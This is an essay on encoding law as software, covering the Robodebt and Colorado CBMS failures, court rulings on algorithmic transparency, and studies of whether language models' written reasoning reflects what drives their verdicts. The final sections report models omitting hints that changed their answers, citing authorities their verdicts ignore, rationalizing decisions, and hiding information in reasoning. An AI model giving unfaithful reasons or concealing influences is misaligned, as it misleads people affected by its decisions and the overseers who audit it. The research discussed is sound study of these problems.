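Programmers can interpret even a numerical rule differently when they write it as code. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes an experiment in which researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software to issue speeding tickets. Robohub reported in 2013 that even rules as simple as speed limits required unexpected thought. For instance, a speed limit does not specify whether driving above it for ten minutes is one offence or, with a reading every second, 600.

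### Fifteen versions of a bankruptcy rule

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams the same extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and recorded how they turned it into software. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. All participants were students or recent graduates. The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including child support, student loans and debts from fraud. Student loans survive unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Each team had to build a tool that asks a debtor questions and reports how the law applies.

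Escher and colleagues chose the extract because part of it is clear and part is vague. All courts agree that they must consider each debt separately, so a father who owes child support may still have his student loan forgiven. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from each kind of team. Some tools stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so the father would not learn that his loan might qualify. Several teams thought a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. When one participant questioned this, their teammate admitted that it didn't seem right but thought it was what the text meant.

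Teams with a law student usually had someone who understood the rule, but their code often didn't reflect that understanding. Most of these teams wrote an outline of questions and answers, which the computer scientist treated as the authority. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. His partner replied that if there was a problem, it was in the outline, and they didn't change the tool. French agencies run a similar risk when programmers work from a specification instead of the statute.

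Judges disagree about how to decide what counts as undue hardship. Most American appeals courts use a three-part test, which asks among other things whether a debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Two of them weigh all the circumstances instead. The teams treated the phrase as follows:

| What the software did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
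|---|---|---|
| Left it out and treated every student loan as unforgivable | 1 | 0 |
| Asked the debtor whether it applied | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced the courts' tests with stricter, more precise questions | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the debtor to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The law students knew the phrase "minimal standard of living" was vague, and most made it more precise because they thought a program needed clear limits. Many replaced it with the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 for a household of four. A mother with three children and an income of $33,000 would fail that condition, and the tool could truthfully give her income as the reason. But courts have forgiven the loans of people above the poverty line, and they allow debtors small comforts, such as a television or a pet.

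At the end, Escher and colleagues asked whether court clerks without legal training should be able to record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, but none of the six law students did.

This was a small study of students who had at most five hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying its results to companies that refine tax software over decades. The conditions were closer to those of a legal hackathon or a small charity. They were also harder than the conditions Merigoux and colleagues recommend, where a lawyer and a programmer work on the same file over several sessions. The one mixed team that got the structure right had worked much as Merigoux and colleagues recommend. Its law student kept returning to the statute, learned what each program file did, and finally wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

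Comparing programs by their wording can exaggerate how much coders disagree. In 2020, three legally trained coders in Australia separately encoded the same four copyright exceptions. Their files shared about 4 percent of their terms and no rules. Many of the differences were only in naming. After researchers tidied up the names and formatting, the files shared about 40 percent of their terms and 17 percent of their rules. Two programs with no terms in common may also give the same verdict in every case.

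gauntlet173, in *ICAIL 2021*, a commentary on an experiment of this kind, suggests a better test. Researchers could tell coders how the rule should behave, without telling them how to write it, and then run cases to see whether the programs behave that way. This would show whether a coding method carries an intended reading into code reliably. Methods do seem to matter, since *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a significant improvement over an earlier experiment. But somebody still has to choose the intended reading.

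### Coding before the vote

Advocates of drafting text and code together argue that the legislature should make this choice. If drafters had coded the heating statute before the vote, within an afternoon they would have found the case of the 82-year-old with oil heating, and they could have settled her allowance with one more sentence in article 7. They would also have had to add brackets to article 8. After the vote, the same questions go to an agency, which has no authority to amend the statute. De Sousa and Andrews add that a government can test a draft in executable form and compare alternatives. It could, for example, count how many pensioners would lose money if the income limit for the supplement applied to everyone.

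Writing legislation as code helps most when its ambiguities are accidental. Legislators sometimes leave a phrase vague because they can't agree on anything more precise. A majority might vote to help pensioners who live alone but split over whether a pensioner with a visiting grandson qualifies. If the drafters had to code "lives alone" before the vote, they could either delay the statute or settle the question themselves in a file that few legislators would read.

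That second possibility is the main objection to early coding. A court usually interprets a phrase after a dispute has arisen, when it has the facts of a case and two parties who know what is at stake. A programmer has to choose a reading in advance, for everyone, and often without knowing there is a choice. Merigoux (2022) points out in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the computer can't reason about law, so the programmer has to capture both the letter and the intent of the text. In *Towards a Flexiformal Legal Domain Model (FlexiLDM)*, Basaran and Kohlhase list "governance by computer scientists" among the risks of law as code, on which a German federal agency is spending millions of euros.

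Diver's concern goes beyond the programmer's competence. He argues that a legal rule takes on its full meaning only when someone interprets it in a particular situation, and that people's ability to argue about that meaning is part of what makes the rule law. He calls this "legality" and contrasts it with "legalism", in which rules are commands that people simply have to follow. Software that carries out a rule automatically gives people no chance to argue about its meaning before it takes effect. Adler could still appeal, but only after she had been refused.

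The strongest reply is that officials have always interpreted statutes before any dispute. The ministry's limit of three nights a week was an interpretation, and a clerk with a paper manual would have applied it as strictly as a program does. Most claimants never go to court, so the alternative to a programmer's reading is usually an unpublished specification or a clerk's habit rather than a judge's ruling. If an agency publishes its code next to the text of the law, as Catala encourages, an advice centre can at least find the limit and challenge it. But outsiders must be able to read the code well enough to notice what it adds to the statute, and the experiment with the planted error suggests that they will need training.

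The OECD says that the text remains binding and that encoding it does not affect its interpretation. That may be true in law, but practice can differ. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate even when it isn't. If every agency, court and company used the same official code, the reading of article 8 built into it would become the ordinary one, and a claimant who preferred the other reading would have to persuade a court that the whole system was wrong. A mistake in the shared code would also affect everyone, though it would be easier to find and correct than the same mistake in twenty separate systems.

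The OECD also wants the interpretive and discretionary parts of a law to stay visible in the code instead of becoming fixed rules. Basaran and Kohlhase similarly propose formalizing only as much as a task requires and leaving the hardest legal terms to people. For Adler's claim, the program would handle her age, income and amount, and ask an official whether she lives alone. This would keep the programmer from deciding that question, but the log would not include the official's reasons, just as Adler's printout did not include the clerk's.

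An agency can also decide who may choose a reading. In the DGFiP's repository, one label marks questions whose legal interpretation the tax authority has validated, and another marks those programmers have implemented. This is better than having a programmer guess, because it records that someone with legal responsibility approved the reading. But the tax authority is also the opposing party whenever a taxpayer disputes a bill. If a court later rejects one of its readings, programmers can correct the code in a single place, but by then taxpayers who never appealed may have paid several years of tax under the rejected reading.

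## Can a system give its true reasons and still decide unlawfully?

A system can give its true reasons and still decide unlawfully, because a program applies an unlawful rule as consistently as a lawful one. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used an unlawful rule to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits.

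### A year's income in 26 equal parts

The government wanted to recover overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. Its program compared the income people reported while on benefits with the tax office's records. Benefit law measured entitlement by the fortnight, but the program divided a person's total income for the year by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

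Take a man who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13. He truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. The program calculates

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

and assigns that income to the fortnights when he had none. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. On an income of A$1,000, he would be entitled to

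550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125

so the program finds that he received A$425 too much each time, or A$5,525 over the 13 fortnights. He owes nothing.

The program can't distinguish this case from that of a woman who earned a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year, claimed the benefit for 13 fortnights and hid her wages.

| | Man with no job while claiming | Woman who hid steady wages |
|---|---|---|
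| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Real income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Debt the program finds | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Debt actually owed | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The counterfactual test exposes the fault if the tester varies the right fact. If she lowers the man's annual income to zero, the debt disappears, so his income was the reason for it. But if she moves his earnings to any other fortnights of the year, the debt stays the same, although in law he owes money only if he had earnings while claiming. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That assumption is often wrong for people with irregular hours, and particularly for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

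### How Robodebt ended

Deanna Amato, a local government employee, brought the case that ended averaging. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the agency replaced the fortnightly income she had reported with averaged tax data, claimed A$2,754, and added a penalty when it did not hear from her. Information Age reported that the agency had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived. She discovered the debt when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87.

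Amato therefore learned nothing about averaging before she lost the money. Her case does not show what the agency told people who did receive their letters, but they could spot the mistake only if they knew it had divided a year's income by 26. Someone who saw only a tax office total and a debt might well have doubted his own records. A letter that explained the division would have given the true reason for the debt, but the debt would still have been unlawful.

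The government conceded the case in November 2019, just before the trial, so the court made its orders by consent. Justice Davies's orders, as reported by The Canberra Times, recorded that the decision-maker had "no probative material" to support the assumption that Amato had earned the same amount each fortnight. The government also agreed that the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of her refund were unlawful. According to court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid, the agency could have asked her employer for information before claiming the money, but had not.

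By then, according to Mortgage Business, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that a settlement with the victims in 2020 came to A$1.2 billion. In the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a later government counted more than 500,000 victims.

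The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its July 2023 report that the scheme's way of averaging income neither produced accurate results nor complied with the rules for calculating it. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", SBS reported. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

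The mistake had not been hard to find. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, notes that legal experts had explained three years earlier why the scheme was wrong in law and mathematics. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual appeals while the scheme continued. The inquiry also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Because averaging was a deliberate policy, checking the software against its specification would not have revealed the mistake.

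### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Programmers accidentally wrote unlawful rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which determines who can receive food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that they embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

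| What CBMS did | What the law provided |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction disqualified someone only if the court found misuse of food stamps |
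| Ignored phone bills when calculating food stamps | Phone charges were a deductible expense |
| Gave food stamps to students working less than 20 hours a week | These students did not qualify |

Citron drew on the notes released with each set of corrected rules, so her count includes only the mistakes that somebody had noticed. People have more reason to report a wrongful refusal than a wrongful award, but wrongful awards also mattered to the federal government, which demanded more than $10 million from Colorado for food stamps overpaid through CBMS. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. A state audit found at least one error in 72 percent of sampled food stamp applications and 41 percent of sampled Medicaid cases. Colorado had launched the system statewide after trying it in a few counties for twenty days.

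County workers reviewed and finalized CBMS's decisions but did not stop the errors. Citron attributes the failure to "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. She cites studies in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected a malfunction, and she expects officials who hear appeals to have the same bias.

Some workers noticed that the program was wrong and entered fictitious data to get around it. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The false entries could get a claimant the right benefit, but they also corrupted the record. If a worker lowered a cancer patient's income on file so that CBMS would approve her, the program would correctly derive the award from a false income figure, and anyone who later checked the reasoning against the file would find nothing wrong with either.

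Citron gives the example of a woman who is staying temporarily with her sister. Under federal food stamp law, people count as homeless if they are staying in someone else's home for up to 90 days, but CBMS decides that she is not. The worker may have entered the details of her stay incorrectly, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives. CBMS also made workers record whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", which no law required, and that answer may have been decisive.

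CBMS kept no record of its intermediate steps, so the woman could not find out whether the worker had made a mistake or the rule was wrong. Correcting her file would be enough to fix a worker's mistake, but the state would have to change a wrong rule for everybody in her position. With a reasoning trace, she would have known which remedy to ask for. The trace could also have shown that the system used the unauthorized question.

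Citron calls CBMS a worst case, but she argues that smaller distortions may be more dangerous because nobody would notice them. A 2007 audit of a similar program in Texas found incorrect decisions in four of six food stamp test cases. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) shows that Colorado was still using CBMS in December 2025 and had paid the company that maintains it at least $315 million since 2018. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that even a moderately complex application could require a worker to go through 80 screens. In 2026, the Colorado General Assembly provided for a redesign of the state's benefits system by July 2028, with new technology built on published, open standards.

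### One mistake, every file

A human official can also apply an unlawful rule, but the mistake affects only the claims that official decides. Suppose Ruth Adler's heating office receives 10,000 claims a year, including 400 from people with incomes between €10,000 and €15,000 who meet every condition of the allowance. If a programmer has mistyped the income limit as €10,000, the program wrongly refuses all 400. If 25 officials share the claims equally and one of them misremembers the limit in the same way, she will wrongly refuse about 16.

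But the program's mistake is easier to trace. Someone can compare its rule with the statute, and the office can then search its files for every refusal that depended on the wrong limit. It could reopen all 400 cases in an afternoon. The official's 16 refusals are scattered through the files, and the office might never find them if she had acted on a hunch and given a different reason each time.

But someone with authority has to order the correction. In Australia, a successful appeal removed one person's debt but left the program unchanged. In Colorado, newspapers reported the unlawful limits on cancer patients in 2005, and programmers took about two years to remove them. Claimants refused under a bad rule can't hope for a more careful official next time, because the program will refuse them again on the same ground.

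Citron argues that American courts underestimate the value of finding such errors. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court deciding how much procedure a person is owed weighs the interest at stake and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost. Suppose an expert would charge $60,000 to find a coding error that has cost one claimant $900. A court that considers only her case will refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same error affects 2,000 claimants, correcting it is worth $1.8 million, and applying the correction to each further case costs almost nothing. Citron therefore wants courts to count every case the software will decide:

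value of finding the error = number of people affected × average loss

Citron's proposal is harder to apply because the number of people affected is often unknown until someone finds the error. Readable rules would reduce the expert's fee. A systems analyst told Citron that deciphering CBMS's code would have been expensive and slow even if the state had published it.

### What courts have required

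Courts have mostly dealt with this problem by requiring governments and companies to disclose how their programs decide. In *Cosby v. Ward*, a 1988 case that Citron cites, an American appeals court found computer-generated benefit notices inadequate because they did not tell claimants they had failed a rule of thumb. A letter to Adler that left out the three-night limit would be open to the same objection.

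Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in two 2019 rulings on programs that assigned teachers to schools. In the first case (no. 2270, April), the law required the administration to satisfy teachers' preferences in order of merit. According to Monterossi's *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency*, the program sent some of the highest-ranked teachers far from home to teach subjects they had not requested, while lower-ranked colleagues got what they wanted. The teachers could see that the results broke the rule, but nobody could tell them why.

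The Council called the results "illogical" and "irrational", and ordered the administration to assign the available posts by rank and preference. It held that a program's rule must be knowable and fully reviewable by a judge. Nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that alone was enough to invalidate the procedure. Fasano, in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione*, describes the ruling as treating the algorithm as a general administrative act, which puts the code under the same kind of review as an agency's written regulation.

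In the second case, the education ministry argued that its algorithm was merely a mathematical version of its instructions. The Consiglio di Stato found this defence insufficient in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). It held that the technical formula must come with explanations that translate it back into the legal rule behind it. The public must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. The software supplier cannot rely on commercial secrecy, because it accepted the need for transparency when it provided its product for use by a public authority.

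The Council also held that the public body with legal authority over the decision must check whether the results are logical and lawful, and take responsibility for them. Lower courts in Rome had wanted a human official to direct the procedure throughout. The Council would let a program make the final decision, and even saw no reason in principle to exclude discretionary decisions, as long as the responsible body could carry out this check. In Australia, disclosure alone would have added little once experts had explained the mistake. Requiring the agency to verify that its own method was legal would have been more useful, although officials who ignored legal advice might have neglected that duty too.

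These requirements suit rules that people have written, since a ministry can translate those into legal language before using them. In a 2021 ruling quoted by Benelli (2025), the Council distinguished a traditional algorithm, which applies preset rules, from machine learning, which constantly works out new criteria from data. According to Monterossi, France's Constitutional Council held in 2018 that the people in charge of an algorithm must understand it well enough to explain in detail how it handled a person's case, which rules out self-learning programs they can't follow.

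A later Italian case resembles Robodebt. A public agency used an algorithm to recalculate payments it had made to a claimant in a mountain area in 2018 and 2019, then demanded some of the money back. According to Chambers and Partners' summary, the regional administrative court in Naples held in 2022 that the agency must give reasons that make the mechanism knowable and comprehensible. A person given such reasons under Robodebt would have seen the division by 26.

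### The procedure actually applied

None of this helps if the explanation is false, as the evidence suggested in a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator refused a woman the court calls CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and supplied a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the operator had turned her down because of her actual profile.

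The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. If the company's actual profile of CK, the person it assessed, differed from the score it sent CK, the company has to explain the difference. The law therefore requires faithful reasons. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it.

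The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. An agency that gave Adler forty pages of executed rules would therefore fail to meet the standard, even if those pages recorded the whole computation faithfully. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which is the information the counterfactual test provides.

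Such a letter could have helped the man with the false debt of A$5,525. Under the invented benefit rules, it would have told him that he would owe nothing if he had earned A$3,900 or less that year. He could have replied that he had earned nothing while claiming, and asked why the rest of the year mattered.

Someone still has to check that the explanation matches the procedure. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it had assigned to her on each factor. He also asked for other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could compare. The company objected that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this objection must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that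 normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

CK has a right to an explanation, which may reveal a reason she considers unfair. If Dun & Bradstreet told her truthfully that it had marked her down because of her address, it would have met its duty to explain, and she would need another legal rule to challenge the use of her address.

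## Can a language model's visible reasoning be what decides the case?

Dun & Bradstreet could have explained its actual procedure more easily if that procedure had been written in ordinary prose. Language models seem to make such a procedure possible. The heating office could give a model the statute and Ruth Adler's file, and instruct it to reason step by step and put its verdict in the last line. The office could then send her the whole text. The model might write that she meets the conditions on age and income but does not live alone, because her grandson sleeps there four nights a week. Researchers call such text a *chain of thought*.

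A model that worked like this would openly make the judgments that rule-based programs leave to people. The nationality program left its user to decide whether a man was of good character and recorded only the answer. A language model can explain in writing why four nights a week does or does not amount to sharing a home, and Adler can dispute that explanation. If the verdict came from what the model wrote, the stated reasons would cover how the facts were classified as well as what was inferred from them.

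### The file stays in view

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from everything before it. By the time it writes the last line of Adler's decision, the preceding text includes its own reasoning, so it is natural to expect the verdict to rest on that reasoning. But the preceding text also includes the whole file. In symbols,

reasoning = g(file)

verdict = f(file, reasoning)

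and nothing forces f to use its second input. The model could compute a refusal directly from the large house on a good street, and the last line would be the same whatever the reasoning above it. The heating office's program can't do this, because the house is not among its inputs.

The verdict can also depend on the reasoning and still have a hidden cause. Suppose the house makes the model more likely to write that a visiting grandson shares the home. The refusal then follows from that sentence, just as the program's refusal followed from the clerk's "no". But Adler will not learn why the model wrote the sentence.

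Different versions of the counterfactual test detect these two faults. A tester can check whether the verdict bypasses the text by changing "four nights" to "two nights" in the written reasoning, leaving the file alone and letting the model finish. She can check whether the house affects the verdict by changing the house in the file and having the model start again.

### Hints that go unmentioned

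Researchers had tried both kinds of test by 2023, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in questions, for example by attributing one answer to an authority figure. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

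If a mistake is inserted into a model's reasoning and the answer stays the same, that is not always a bad sign. A model that can still see the case file may correct the mistake, as a judge would ignore a slip in her own notes. But then the written reasoning is not the decision procedure, and a party who refuted a sentence in it might not have refuted anything that affected the decision.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models built for step-by-step reasoning by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that the reasoning discloses what changed the answer.

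Young repeated the test on twelve models that anyone can download, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The worst model mentioned the hint in 39.7 percent of its influenced answers, and the best, a recent DeepSeek model, did so in 89.9 percent. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

Even with the best of these scores, one in ten influenced answers lacks its real explanation, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones. The rates also depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. When Young classified the same answers by three methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. These tests used exam questions with planted hints, which are quite different from a benefits file, but a hint is much like Adler's house in that it should not affect the answer and may do so anyway.

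Many models write a long working text before a tidier answer for the user. Young also reports that a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. An office would probably send Adler the answer, which could leave out a reason that appears in the working text.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful as evidence. Baker and colleagues argue that a monitor may learn a lot from a chain of thought even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. An auditor who searched the heating office's traces for remarks about expensive houses might well catch some improper refusals. But the absence of such remarks wouldn't show that the other refusals were proper.

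### Swapping the legal authority

Legal reasoning, unlike an exam answer, names the statute, precedent or clause behind the verdict. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the authority it names. They used seven open models: five general-purpose models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, one model with 70 billion, and their reconstruction of a model trained for legal reasoning.

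They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority in the question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without his consent. The model first has to say whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article in the question should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

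Sadhu and colleagues instructed the models to name the authority they relied on, and the models named the right one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. The verdicts changed much less reliably:

| Task | What changed in the question | Verdict changed | Verdict changed in cases where it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the state violate this article? | Article 8 became Article 3 | 31–59% | 21–53% |
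| Is this the main subject of the US Supreme Court opinion? | Criminal procedure became economic activity | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Does the confidentiality agreement contain this obligation? | A duty to give notice of compelled disclosure became a ban on solicitation | 43–50% | 50–67% |
| Which of five holdings belongs to the cited case? | The precedent's name became "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% | Not tested |

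The ranges run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. The third column is hard to interpret by itself because the same verdict can be correct under both authorities. If the facts violate neither article, for example, a model should answer "no violation" twice. The last column therefore gives Sadhu and colleagues' results for only the cases in which the correct verdicts differ. A model that always answered correctly would score 100 percent there. The highest score was 67 percent, and on the human rights task one model changed its verdict in barely a fifth of the cases.

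Some of this shortfall must be ordinary error. If a model answers each version correctly 80 percent of the time, and its mistakes on the two versions are unrelated, its verdicts will differ in only

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

or 68 percent of the pairs. But error doesn't seem to explain everything. The most accurate model on the human rights task, Qwen3-8B, was right in 88.9 percent of the cases it answered about Article 8. By the same rough calculation its verdicts should have differed in about 80 percent of the pairs, and they differed in 48.1 percent.

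Some of the changes also had causes other than the law. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human rights question without altering its meaning, the five models changed their verdicts in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of cases. They ran this check on only one task. When they replaced Article 8 with a made-up authority, two of the five models changed their verdicts more often than they had for Article 3. The models may react to any unfamiliar wording, or they may be right to change their verdicts, since nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist and half of the sampled cases were real violations of Article 8. Sadhu and colleagues regard the problem as unresolved.

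The samples were small, with thirty cases per model in most comparisons and only ten to twelve for the confidentiality agreements where the verdicts should differ. One model changed its verdict 31 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13.8 to 48.3 percent. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Neither the 70-billion-parameter model nor the one trained for law did consistently better than the rest.

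The low scores on the task with "Doe v. Roe" are the weakest evidence of unfaithfulness. The excerpt around the citation often contains enough to identify the right holding, so a good lawyer might also give the same answer without the name. Sadhu and colleagues concede that the citation may be redundant there rather than ignored.

They also used the models' internal activity to estimate when each verdict became fixed, and checked whether the model named the authority again afterward. On the Supreme Court task, Qwen3-14B named it again in every case, yet changed its verdict least often, 30 percent of the time. The model trained for law never named it again and changed its verdict 70 percent of the time. How often a model repeats a legal rule's name is evidently a poor guide to whether its verdict depends on the rule. An instruction hidden in the facts could also often make the models give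 a particular verdict.

The high naming rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the question already contained the authority and the models usually repeated it in their opening sentence. A reader therefore learns almost nothing from finding the right article in a model's reasons, since it will nearly always be there whether or not it affected the verdict.

### Training a model to reason forwards

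The link between written reasoning and verdict might be stronger in a model trained for it. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Juris Policy Optimization, a training method applied to Chinese criminal cases. The model has to write four steps in order: the relevant facts, the applicable articles of the criminal code, the charge and the sentence.

In the first stage of training, a larger "teacher" model writes sample reasoning for many decided cases, and a smaller model learns to imitate it. Because the teacher sees the court's judgment as well as the facts, it can work backwards from the result. In early experiments it did, giving the result first and then an explanation. Kang and colleagues rewrote its instructions so that it was required to reason from the facts to the sentence.

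In the second stage, the smaller model writes its own reasoning, and the training procedure adjusts it to earn a higher score:

score = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.0625 × completeness + 0.1875 × consistency

Completeness means all four steps are present and not too short. Consistency means the articles are statistically likely given the facts, the charge matches the articles, and the sentence is typical for the charge.

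Kang and colleagues then ran a counterfactual test. Collaborators with legal training edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The model's articles, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires in 43 percent of cases before training, 61 percent after the first stage and 83 percent after both. The fully trained model reached only 60 percent when the teacher's samples had put the answer first.

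These large improvements suggest that a model learns to rationalize from the examples it is given. But Kang and colleagues go too far when they take the result as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction, because they edited the facts rather than the reasoning. A model that predicted the sentence directly from the drug quantity and ignored its own written reasoning would also pass the test, as would a well-trained network that wrote nothing. Testing the text would require changing the drug quantity in the model's first written step while leaving the case file unchanged.

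Somov and colleagues have run this kind of test outside law. Sadhu and colleagues tested twelve models on four sets of tasks. They report that when they altered an intermediate result and prompted a model again, its answer often did not change.

The consistency score has a similar weakness. It rewards a charge that fits the stated articles and a sentence that fits the stated charge, but a model skilled at justifying a decision it had already made would produce both. Three legal experts rated the reasoning in 800 cases and found the sentencing step satisfactory 70 percent of the time after full training, up from 47 percent after the first stage. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this shows that the reasons became more plausible.

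A trace could also be faithful and wrong. In one of the published examples, a man pushes his neighbour during a quarrel over drainage pipes, and the neighbour falls and breaks a leg. In its reasoning, the model starts from about a year in prison and reduces this to ten months because the man turned himself in. The court gave him twelve months, and the facts printed with the case don't mention him turning himself in. If this detail did shorten the predicted sentence, the model gave its true reason, but the detail wasn't in the facts it was given.

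### One question at a time

Breaking a case into smaller questions can also strengthen the link. Young cites Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that models reasoned more faithfully when they split a question into sub-questions before answering, as judged by how well the intermediate steps agreed with the final answers. Kang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing criminal cases, including a tree of legal issues, and their four steps gave the most accurate sentences. But they didn't compare how faithful the reasoning was under each method.

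Splitting a case into separate questions helps most if each question comes with only the facts it needs. The heating office could ask one copy of the model how many nights a week the grandson stays and another whether that many nights amounts to sharing a home. If neither copy saw the description of the house, it could not influence their answers.

Somebody must then decide which facts go with which question, and that decision can settle the case. A designer who was thinking of lodgers and grandchildren might give the model the number of nights but not who the visitor is. If an agency sent Adler a different carer every night, the model would refuse her without being given the fact that the visitors were carers. Even on a small question, the reason the model states may not be what caused its answer. It could still treat students as permanent residents because of some pattern in its training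 data, and give a different reason.

### A verdict from the text alone

The strictest design removes the file before the verdict. One model reads the file and writes the reasoning, and a second model, which sees only that text, gives the verdict. In symbols,

verdict = h(reasoning)

and the route from file to verdict that bypasses the text has gone. If the tester now changes "four nights" to "two nights", the second model has nothing else to go on. For the final step, the stated reasons are faithful by construction.

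This only means something if the designer takes care over what the reasoning contains. If the reasoning ends with "the claim therefore fails", the second model will copy the conclusion, and the first model will have decided the case. If the reasoning quotes the whole file, the second model will see the house too. Even without these leaks, the choice of words can carry a message. Young reports that Roger and Greenblatt showed language models can encode information in their reasoning that a human reader doesn't see.

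The second model can also draw on information that isn't in the text. If the reasoning leaves out the income limit, a model trained on thousands of pages about means-tested benefits may still assume there is one and refuse a claimant because of it. Lyu and colleagues avoided this by having the model write its reasoning as code, which an ordinary program then executes, so no second model can add anything. This requires a case that can be expressed in code, whereas prose was appealing because it could handle terms like "lives alone".

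Removing the file does not remove the hidden cause of the reasoning. The first model still reads about the house, which may still make it more likely to write that the grandson shares Adler's home. The second model will then refuse her for that stated reason.

### Would a reader notice what is missing?

If a design can't guarantee that reasons are complete, the parties might still catch the gaps by reading them carefully. Park, Deng and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They showed each of 800 online participants one example of a model's moral judgment about a scenario with a picture, along with the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a deliberate flaw.

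| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| A step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 |

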